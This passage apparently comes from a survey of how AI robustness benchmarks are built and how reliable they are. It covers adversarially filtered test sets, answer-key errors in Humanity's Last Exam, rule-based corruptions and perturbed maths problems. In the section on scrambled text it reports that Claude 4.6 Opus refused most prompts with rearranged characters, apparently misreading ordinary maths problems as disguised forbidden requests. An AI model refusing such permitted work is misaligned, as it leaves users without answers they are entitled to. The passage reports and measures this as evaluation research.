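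Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. They measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original item and every edited version right.

| Task | Original test score | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a sentence is true of two pictures (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
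| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| What a phrase such as "with forks" attaches to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items were not much harder for people. Team members who had not written the edits tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their score on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3 to 93.9. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading-comprehension dataset where the model's score fell by 15.1.

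Consistency is harder to interpret because it falls as a set gets larger, even if the errors are unrelated. The picture task has about two edited items per original, so a model with independent errors would get all three right about 0.764 × 0.611² ≈ 29% of the time. The measured 30.1% therefore adds little to the two accuracies. In the parsing task, each set has one original and one edited sentence, so independent errors would give 0.647 × 0.460 ≈ 30%, but the parser got both right only 17.3% of the time. It usually attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences, whatever the phrase meant, and so got one right and the other wrong.

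Most edits took one to three minutes, so one person could make a thousand in about a week. Parsing edits were the exception and took 15 minutes each.

### Keeping only the examples that a model fails

Adversarial filtering uses a model to decide which existing examples to keep. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used it to build ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). ImageNet-A is a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. They downloaded user-tagged images, mainly from Flickr and the nature site iNaturalist, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image. They dropped an image if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

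For dragonflies, this cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925. Hendrycks and colleagues then limited how often any one confusion could appear, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the set. This left 1,452 photographs, from which they chose 80 by hand. Graduate students memorised the classes so that they could reject images that showed more than one of them.

DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on standard photographs of the same classes. The researchers put human accuracy at roughly 90%. The errors therefore carried over from one network to another. Many seemed to come from spurious features, with networks predicting "hummingbird" for images containing a feeder and "nail" for images containing wood.

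The 2% does not measure how often such networks fail on photographs from the web. Under the strict rule for keeping an image, the filter kept only 11% of the dragonfly photographs. The networks also date from the 2010s, and larger models trained on web images have since done far better on ImageNet-A.

AFLite is a gentler filter that removes the easiest examples instead of keeping only the hardest. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a test of common sense, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied it more widely, including to ImageNet. The procedure begins by converting every example to a list of numbers, an embedding, with a pretrained model. It then repeats three steps:

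1. Split the remaining examples at random many times, and each time train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part and predict the labels in the other.
2. Give each example a predictability score, the fraction of those predictions that were correct.
3. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to k of them, provided that they score at least a threshold τ.

AFLite stops when a pass removes fewer than k examples or the dataset reaches a target size. If a simple classifier can repeatedly predict an example's label from its embedding, the example probably contains a shortcut, and nobody has to know in advance what the shortcut is. AFLite computes the embeddings once, so it needs much less computation than earlier filters, which retrained a large model on every pass.

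### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the largest recent test built from questions that models got wrong. It has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. Most people could not answer them either, so HLE measures the limits of a model's knowledge and reasoning more than its robustness. But its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, selected the questions in much the same way as those in the datasets above.

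Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited specialists to submit questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* and received them from nearly 1,000 people in 50 countries. Each question needed a written solution and a short, checkable answer that a web search would not quickly find. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for everyone whose question they accepted.

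Before submitting a question, the contributor had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them produced questions that went to human review. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees commented on each question, and organisers and trained experts chose the final set from those the reviewers rated highly. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

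The first scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8.0% for o1 and, on the text-only questions, 13.4% for o3-mini. The screening models scored above zero because their answers vary from one run to the next.

Scores rose quickly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to February 2026 on the text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 39.0% and GPT-5.2 33.4%. Later in the year, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 of the physics questions, and 65% of the solutions reached the right answer. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier scores, because Yeadon and colleagues had first removed unsuitable questions and corrected wrong answers in the key.

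### Why selecting for failure concentrates label errors

Suppose a benchmark's makers start with 1,000 candidate questions, and the answer key is wrong for 100 of them. A model's answers match the key on 80% of the 900 correctly keyed questions and on 5% of the 100 incorrectly keyed ones. If the makers keep only the questions where the model's answer doesn't match the key, they keep 180 correctly keyed questions and 95 incorrectly keyed ones. The share of questions with a wrong key rises from 10% to 34.5% (95 / 275).

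In general, let e be the share of candidates with a wrong key, and let a and b be the rates at which the model matches the key on sound and wrong items. The share of wrong keys among the items kept is

e(1 − b) / [e(1 − b) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

When people keep only the examples a model gets wrong, a better model leaves a higher proportion of faulty examples, because it removes more of the valid ones and hardly any of the faulty ones.

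| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong items kept | Share of kept items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 95 | 17.4% |
| 80% | 180 | 95 | 34.5% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 67.9% |

Human checking can undo this only if it is accurate. In the 80% case, reviewers would have to catch 75 of the 95 wrong items, without rejecting any sound ones, to get back to the original 10%.

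Adversarial NLI follows the same pattern. Checkers confirmed 62% of the disagreements with BERT but only 49% of those with the stronger RoBERTa. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar pattern when they applied a version of AFLite to two NLI test sets for which five people had labelled every example. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less those people agreed about the remaining examples. Low agreement may mean that a sentence is ambiguous rather than that its label is wrong, but a single fixed label is also a poor basis for scoring answers about an ambiguous sentence.

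Even a small initial error rate in Humanity's Last Exam would have left many wrong answer keys among the questions that reached reviewers. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and 95% of those got past the models, about 2,000 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 15%, would have been wrong. This estimate is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, so the attempts were not all separate questions.

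### How many of the exam's answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, estimated in 2025 that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions have answers that conflict with the published literature. It made this estimate using its own literature-search tools and human experts.

The organisers' estimates are lower. Phan and colleagues had experts from American universities review 200 questions and let the question writers answer any criticism. They removed or revised questions with the kinds of problem they had found, then audited another 200. The experts still disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of them, with a sampling error of about five points either way. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%.

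Phan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the rule for counting errors. Their 18% would become 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, because one reviewer sometimes misses an old paper or a basic concept that another knows. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The counting rule explains most of the difference well. The point about unpublished experiments is weaker, since it explains why the literature might not support an answer but not why it would contradict one.

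Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the reference solution separately, several frontier models attempted each question eight times, and staff experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for flawed questions, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain" group.

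These counts do not mean that 73% of the exam is wrong, because a revised question may have had a mistake only in its reference solution, which does not affect scores, and many uncertain questions may be fine. The effect on scores better indicates how many errors matter. The last two columns below cover only text-only items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
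|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

Apart from random variation between runs, only the changed items can alter a model's total score. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on them and 7.8 points overall, so they make up about 26% of the text-only exam (7.8 / 29.9). The same calculation gives the same share for the other two models. This share is closer to FutureHouse's figure than to the organisers' 15.4%, although it covers all subjects and includes repairs to wording and notation. The gains may be slightly inflated, because models helped find the suspect items and the corrections could favour answers that models tend to give.

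In a smaller check, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions while preparing their physics study and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

Because between 15% and 26% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score only about 75–85% on the original exam. This mattered little when the best score was 13%, but models now score much closer to that limit. Phan and colleagues have since paid for reports of errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending.

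### Bias towards the target model

A test made from one model's failures is a poor way to compare that model with others, even if the answer key is perfect. Suppose models A and B each get 90 of 100 questions right but miss different ones. On a test made of A's ten failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that selecting examples a target model gets wrong rewards developers for making a model different from the target instead of better. They also object that the test drops skills the target has already mastered. If the target handles negation well, few questions about negation will remain, and a later model that handles it badly will lose almost no points.

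Phang and colleagues measured the bias by filtering four datasets with each of 18 language models and testing all 18 on what was left. Every model scored lower on the filtered sets, so filtering with one model also made the data harder for the others. On one NLI dataset, where guessing gives 33%, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. Part of this instability is noise, since small differences can reorder models that all score close to chance.

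People who write examples to fool a model can produce the same bias. The RoBERTa models targeted in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the test sets from those rounds. The older BERT, trained on similar data up to the same point, scored 32.6% and 33.4%. BERT's scores were about chance, so they don't make it the better model. RoBERTa scored below chance because workers had picked the examples that it got wrong.

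The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam do not clearly show this pattern. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, about the same as the screening models, although it was not one of them. This may be partly because a question was accepted only if several models from different companies got it wrong.

Kiela and colleagues recommend this kind of variety, with target models of many different designs. The RoBERTa scores show that copies of one design are not enough. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a mixed group of models and advise against using the target model's own score to judge how hard a test is. Neither step deals with the contested labels that filtering collects. For these labels, they propose gathering more human judgements and scoring a model on how well it predicts the whole spread of answers.

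Bowman and Dahl want larger test sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data, rather than sets of examples selected because models fail on them. Labels would be thoroughly checked, and experts would add items, such as contrast sets, to fill known gaps. Testers who want an adversarial element could hold a separate contest to measure how much effort it takes to fool each of several systems. Their approach would avoid the bias that comes from selecting for failure, but it would be expensive. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

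## Changing existing examples by fixed rules

People must check the label of every example they write or collect, so large test sets take a lot of work. A program can produce hard examples with less work by altering ones that already have correct labels. If it adds fog to a photograph of a fox, the correct label is still "fox", so nobody has to label the photograph again.

The tester chooses a function T that takes an input x and a severity setting s. Applying T to a labelled example (x, y) gives new examples (T(x, s), y′), where y′ is the correct label for the changed input. For fog and most other image distortions, y′ is the same as y. For an arithmetic problem with new numbers, the tester computes y′ with a formula. In some tests the tester does not know y′ but knows how the model's answers to x and T(x, s) should compare. For example, adding an insult to a customer's message should not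 make a model rate the message as more positive.

Since T does not depend on the model under test, every model is tested on the same examples, and none is disadvantaged by having them designed to fool it. But the tester must be right about how T affects the label, because one mistake in the rule can mislabel thousands of examples.

### Corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs.

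| Type | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Where possible, the program adds random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

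Let E(f, c, s) be the error rate of model f on photographs with corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model. They chose AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

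Suppose a test has only two corruptions, and two models have these error rates in percent:

| Model | Clean photographs | Brightness, severities 1–5 | Sum | Fog, severities 1–5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 44, 47, 50, 53, 56 | 250 | 65, 73, 80, 88, 94 | 400 |
| New model | 20 | 22, 23, 25, 27, 28 | 125 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 300 |

The new model's CE is 125 / 250 = 50% for brightness and 300 / 400 = 75% for fog, so its mCE is 62.5%. Without the division, fog would count for more than brightness because it causes more errors.

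A low mCE can also come from high accuracy on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore propose a second measure, the relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error rate at every severity before dividing. For brightness this gives (125 − 5 × 20) / (250 − 5 × 40) = 50%, but for fog it gives (300 − 100) / (400 − 200) = 100%. Fog adds as many errors for the new model as for the reference, so the new model's lower total error under fog comes entirely from its lower clean error rate.

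Between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-50 in 2015, the error rate of image classifiers on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE), which is scaled so that AlexNet's is 100%, was 76.7%. But its relative mCE, which measures how much error rises when images are corrupted, was no better than AlexNet's. VGG-11, released between the two, had a clean error rate of 31.0% but made as many errors as AlexNet on JPEG-compressed photographs.

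Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, although their frequencies vary by application. Camera traps often take pictures in fog and darkness but seldom through frosted glass, so the separate CE values are more useful to an ecologist than mCE.

A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by sliding it one pixel at a time. The score is based on how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next, so it needs no labels.

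Scores on ImageNet-C depend heavily on the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on its corruptions, and augmentations that resemble them can raise the score. Blur and compression are also common in web photographs, so researchers later built LAION-C from more artificial distortions.

### Mild distortions that cause large drops

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies the same approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It uses 42 distortions at three severities each and seven on-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. The later conference version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same conclusions.

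The figures below are averages over nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding on which they scored 85–91% with unaltered images.

| Change to the picture | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Strong reduction in brightness | 1.6 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 |
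| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Turning upside down | 10.3 |

Resizing and elastic distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how distorted a picture looks to people poorly predicts how hard it is for a model.

Comparing mild glass blur with strong dimming gives weak evidence for this because each distortion has its own severity scale, and the scales are not comparable. Glass blur alone is better evidence, since the models lost the most accuracy at the lowest of its three settings and the least at the highest, although the picture looks worse at each step. Saxena and colleagues suspect that spatial distortions reduce accuracy because the models process a picture as a grid of small patches, and moving pixels disrupts those patches. That would fit the small effect of dimming, but it does not explain why stronger glass blur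 reduces accuracy less.

Flipping a picture or inverting its colours can change the correct answer, so these alterations may exaggerate the models' fragility. If a question asks what colour a car is or which person stands on the left, the stored answer may be wrong for the altered picture. MMBench has questions about colour and position, and Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed.

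They also tested the models without the pictures. Average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge. A model that answers from the text alone will look robust to any change in the picture. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher on average with distorted pictures than with clean ones. This is probably noise, because with 532 questions the sampling error on its clean score alone is about two points.

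Saxena and colleagues also computed an mCE for MMBench, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best score, 62.9%. Its error rate on clean pictures was 9.3% and Gemma's was 14.7%, a ratio of 63.3%, so the mCE adds almost nothing to what clean accuracy already shows. The other models' mCEs are also within about seven points of their clean-error ratios.

### Three kinds of test for text

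Software engineers often test a program one behaviour at a time, without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020) adapted this practice to language models in a method called CheckList. The user lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three types of test for each. The failure rates below are for Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019.

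| Type of test | What it checks | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple examples with known labels | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | An edit that should leave the answer alone | Naming a different city in a message to an airline should not change its sentiment | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | An edit that should move the answer a known way, if at all | Adding "You are lame" should not make a message more positive | 34.6% |

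Templates generate many examples at once. The sentence about the food comes from a pattern with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, so 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things give 1,000 sentences. The 76.4% failure rate therefore applies to variations on one sentence and is not an estimate of how often the service misread negation in customers' messages.

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so they work on unlabelled messages. For the same reason, they miss consistent mistakes. For example, a model that rates every message as neutral passes all the invariance tests.

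A high failure rate can also reflect a mismatch between the test and the model. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed 81.8%. Both had been trained to classify sentiment using examples labelled only positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, but the models had not been trained to give neutral sentences a probability in that range.

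CheckList was designed to find faults, and it did this well. In a user study, people who worked with language models wrote about twice as many tests with it as without it, and found almost three times as many bugs. The reported failure rates are now out of date because they describe small models and services from 2019.

### Word problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a public set of school word problems, and language models may have been trained on copies of its test questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates from which a program can write new versions. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) prints one of the templates in full. In it, a cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and sautés a batch of them in a certain time, and the question is how long it takes to peel and sauté all the shrimps. The program makes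 a new version in four steps.

1. Pick a name and a food from two lists.
2. Draw the number peeled per minute, p, from 4 to 15, the batch size, b, from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, the minutes per batch, t, from 5 to 20, and the total, n, from 60 to 200 in steps of 10.
3. Draw again unless p and b both divide n, so that the answer is a whole number.
4. Compute the answer as n / p + (n / b) × t.

With p = 6, b = 30, t = 10 and n = 90, the answer is 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 minutes. With p = 5, b = 20, t = 7 and n = 140, it is 28 + 7 × 7 = 77 minutes.

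Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers. They read ten random versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They then generated 50 versions of every template and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the 100 original questions than they did on average on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did.

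They suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training, and went on to hypothesise that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. (GSM1k, a set of newly written questions in the same style, tests the first suggestion more directly.)

The statistics do not support such a broad conclusion. A model that gets about 80 of the 100 original questions right has a standard error of four points on that score, however many new versions it answers. Fifty versions of one template are also not fifty independent questions, because if the template is hard for a model, the model will tend to fail many of them. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Performance changed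 significantly for only eight of the 20, even before any correction for multiple tests.

Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close, Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured a question's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so an extra digit adds about one. Once they allowed for this load, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Some of the apparent failure to reason was therefore probably trouble with arithmetic on larger numbers. Those four models may still have become less accurate, though, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a drop of two or three points.

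Mondorf and colleagues also object to random sampling, but because it can miss the versions a model is most likely to fail. Their method searches a template's slots one at a time for values that push the model's internal state, as it answers, far from the states recorded during correct answers to the same template. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models, all from 2024, scores fell from those on the original questions by up to five times as much as with random sampling. The search makes the test closer to a worst-case test than an average-case one, and it will favour hard arithmetic if that is what makes the model fail.

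Newer models withstand many surface changes to test questions. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to add paraphrases, typos, format changes and irrelevant sentences to 100 questions at five levels of severity, and filtered out versions that changed the meaning. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept more than 80% of their original accuracy for every type of change at every level. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported drops of up to 65% from a single irrelevant clause. Golsefid's irrelevant sentences did much less harm, although the two studies worded their additions differently. Only one of four models, the older GPT-4o-mini, fell below 80% of its original accuracy, and its overall score, which gives more weight to heavily altered questions, fell from 0.89 to 0.68.

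All four models did fall below 80% of their original accuracy when the message also contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard the problem. Golsefid still counts the original answer as correct, which is debatable because a model that obeys the last instruction in a user's message may be doing what the user wants.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are extending templates to olympiad problems by replacing the answer formula with a short program. Rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The researchers picked these two problems as examples, so the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

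Recomputing the answer is also harder for harder problems. In one of their templates, the task is to write a length in a triangle as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. The program finds the fraction by trying denominators up to 999, which works for the original triangle, where the length is 702/49. But the template also allows a triangle with BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40, for which the exact denominator is 448,709. The program would return the wrong m + n, so a model's correct answer would be marked wrong.

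### Edits that break the solution method

A model could pass every test of this kind by remembering a method and putting in the new numbers. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when the method no longer applies. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems, and made two versions of each, both with a different answer from the original. The simple edit keeps the solution method, while the hard edit changes about as little of the text but makes the old method fail. Twelve PhD students made the edits by hand, because no general rule can find the few words on which a solution depends.

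In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these put the three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit between the first and the third. That leaves 10 × 2 = 20 of the 720 possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it solved the original problem instead and answered 1/12.

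| Model | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The two reasoning models' scores hardly changed on the simple edits, which is some evidence that they had not memorised answers. All 18 models in the study did much worse on the hard edits, but Huang and colleagues had asked for changes that require harder techniques, so scores would have dropped even for a model that had never seen the originals. The drop therefore does not show that the models were applying old methods blindly.

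The models' written solutions are more informative. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorised methods. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could mislead it on the hard version, as one would expect if it copies methods. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

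### Scrambled text, refusals and unfinished answers

Changing the numbers in a problem can make it harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried to avoid this by leaving the mathematics alone and rewriting only the text. They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, and 13 rewritings that a short program can reverse:

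- Three change the words, for instance by swapping some for their opposites and defining the swaps in the prompt.
- Three mix in a second problem, line by line, word by word or character by character.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word.
- Four lay the text out in a grid, for instance in a line that snakes back and forth.

For all but one of the rewritings, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it. The exception, which needs no explanation, puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives.

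| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open weights) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |

Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, five of them with open weights. The worst-affected open model lost up to 54% on average, and some open models scored zero on particular rewritings. Claude's drop, by contrast, came from refusing most prompts that involved rearranging characters. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to disguise a forbidden request.

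How to count refusals depends on what the score is for. A refusal is a failure for a user who needs the answer, but counting it as one gives a misleading measure of reasoning. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 scrambled problems and solves 48 of the other 50. Its accuracy is 48% if refusals count as failures and 96% if they are left out. The second figure may overstate the model's reasoning ability, since the problems it accepts may be the easier ones. If it had tried all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 98%. The fairest report gives the shares of correct, wrong and refused answers separately.

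Sometimes a refusal is the correct answer. Golsefid also rewrote the school problems to make them unanswerable, and gave models credit for pointing this out. The models did this more than 90% of the time when essential information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four models scored only 7–8% and usually calculated a number anyway. A benchmark that counts every refusal as a failure would reward this behaviour.

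Token limits raise a similar problem. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and counted unfinished answers as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. Many of those answers probably ran into the limit, and the score doesn't show how many would have been correct if finished.

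The 32,000-token limit cannot be the main explanation for Qwen3-30B's low score on text that snakes up and down a grid. The model solved about 1% of these problems, and its answers averaged 13,000 tokens. With that average, at most 41% of the answers could have reached the limit. At least 59% therefore ended on their own, and nearly all of those were wrong.

A fixed token limit is reasonable if users will face the same one, but a comparison of models should use equal limits or report accuracy at several different limits. On their public leaderboard for MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-R1 about 65,000 tokens and QwQ-32B half as many, so part of any difference in accuracy between the two may come from the limits.

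Golikov and colleagues argue that their rewritings keep the difficulty constant because a person with pen and paper could undo them. But undoing them is an extra step, and a model can fail at it without being any worse at mathematics. The results suggest that this step matters a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked left and right, which leaves every other line reading normally, but only 65% when it snaked up and down, which breaks up every word. Asking the models only to restore the text would show how much of the loss comes from this step.

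Golikov and colleagues tried to remove this step by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone. This is a real weakness, but it comes from having a lot of earlier work in the context rather than from unfamiliar formatting.

### Changes before and during a robot's task

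Unlike a photograph or a maths problem, a robot's surroundings can change during a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) therefore distinguishes static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, from runtime changes, which happen while it is moving. It builds on 40 simulated tabletop tasks from the older LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a can of soup into a basket. The best robot policies (models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements) now complete almost all the original tasks.

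The benchmark has 22 static shifts and 20 runtime changes, which affect the objects, the scene, the camera, the robot, the timing of its actions and the wording of the instruction. Its developers set aside eight tasks for testing. They also reviewed videos of every altered task in six rounds and removed combinations that were impossible to carry out. This risk is specific to robots, since a rule that moves a basket may put it out of reach.

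They tested 17 policies. Static shifts lowered the average success rate by 25 to 42 points, depending on the policy, and runtime changes lowered it by 17 to 33. The mean loss over all 17 was 32.1 points for static shifts and 26.5 for runtime changes. This does not mean that robots cope better with surprises, because the two sets contain different changes. Seven pairs of matched changes allow a fairer comparison. These are two of them for LingBot-VA, the policy with the best results on runtime changes:

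| Change | Success if made before the task | Success if made during the task |
|---|---|---|
| The receptacle is in a different position | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| The camera is different | 6.3% | 60.8% |

The first result probably occurs because the robot has already begun moving towards the old position. A camera change halfway through the task affects only the remainder, whereas one present from the start affects the whole task. A tester who used only static shifts would overestimate this policy's ability to follow a moving target and underestimate its ability to cope with a camera knocked during the task.

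Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success under runtime changes either. FastWAM completed 97.8% of the original tasks and π0.5 completed 93.3%, but under runtime changes FastWAM completed 70.1% and π0.5 completed 73.8%. In some trials, policies moved towards an object's usual position after testers had moved the object, or made the same grasping movement after testers had removed it. The developers note that this behaviour does not prove the policies had memorised their training tasks.

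### What the rules miss

A rule covers only the changes that its author thought of. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on shopfronts, the most harmful change was from Canadian shopfronts to French ones, which none of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions can produce. Adding more rules of the same kind does not fill such gaps. The 133 settings of *VLM-RobustBench* include ten ways of changing colour and tone, but none that puts a familiar object in an unfamiliar room. A model can therefore do well on a long list of corruptions and still fail in a new country or hospital, so testers also need real data from such places.

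An edit can also change how hard an example is. Larger numbers make the arithmetic longer, a model has to decode scrambled text before using it, and thick fog may hide the object altogether. As with data from new places, the score alone doesn't show how much of a drop comes from this added difficulty and how much from fragility.

Testers can measure some of the added difficulty by asking people to attempt both versions, as Gardner and colleagues did with their hand-edited examples. If people do equally well on both and the model does not, the edit has probably exposed a weakness of the model. Human scores are less useful for tasks such as arithmetic that anyone can do given enough time. For these, testers can record a feature such as the size of the numbers and compare examples that match on it. This method works only for sources of difficulty that testers have thought to measure. Mirzadeh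 and colleagues did consider the size of their numbers and judged the ranges close enough, but a reanalysis more than a year later showed that the new numbers were larger.

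## Computing small changes that make a model fail

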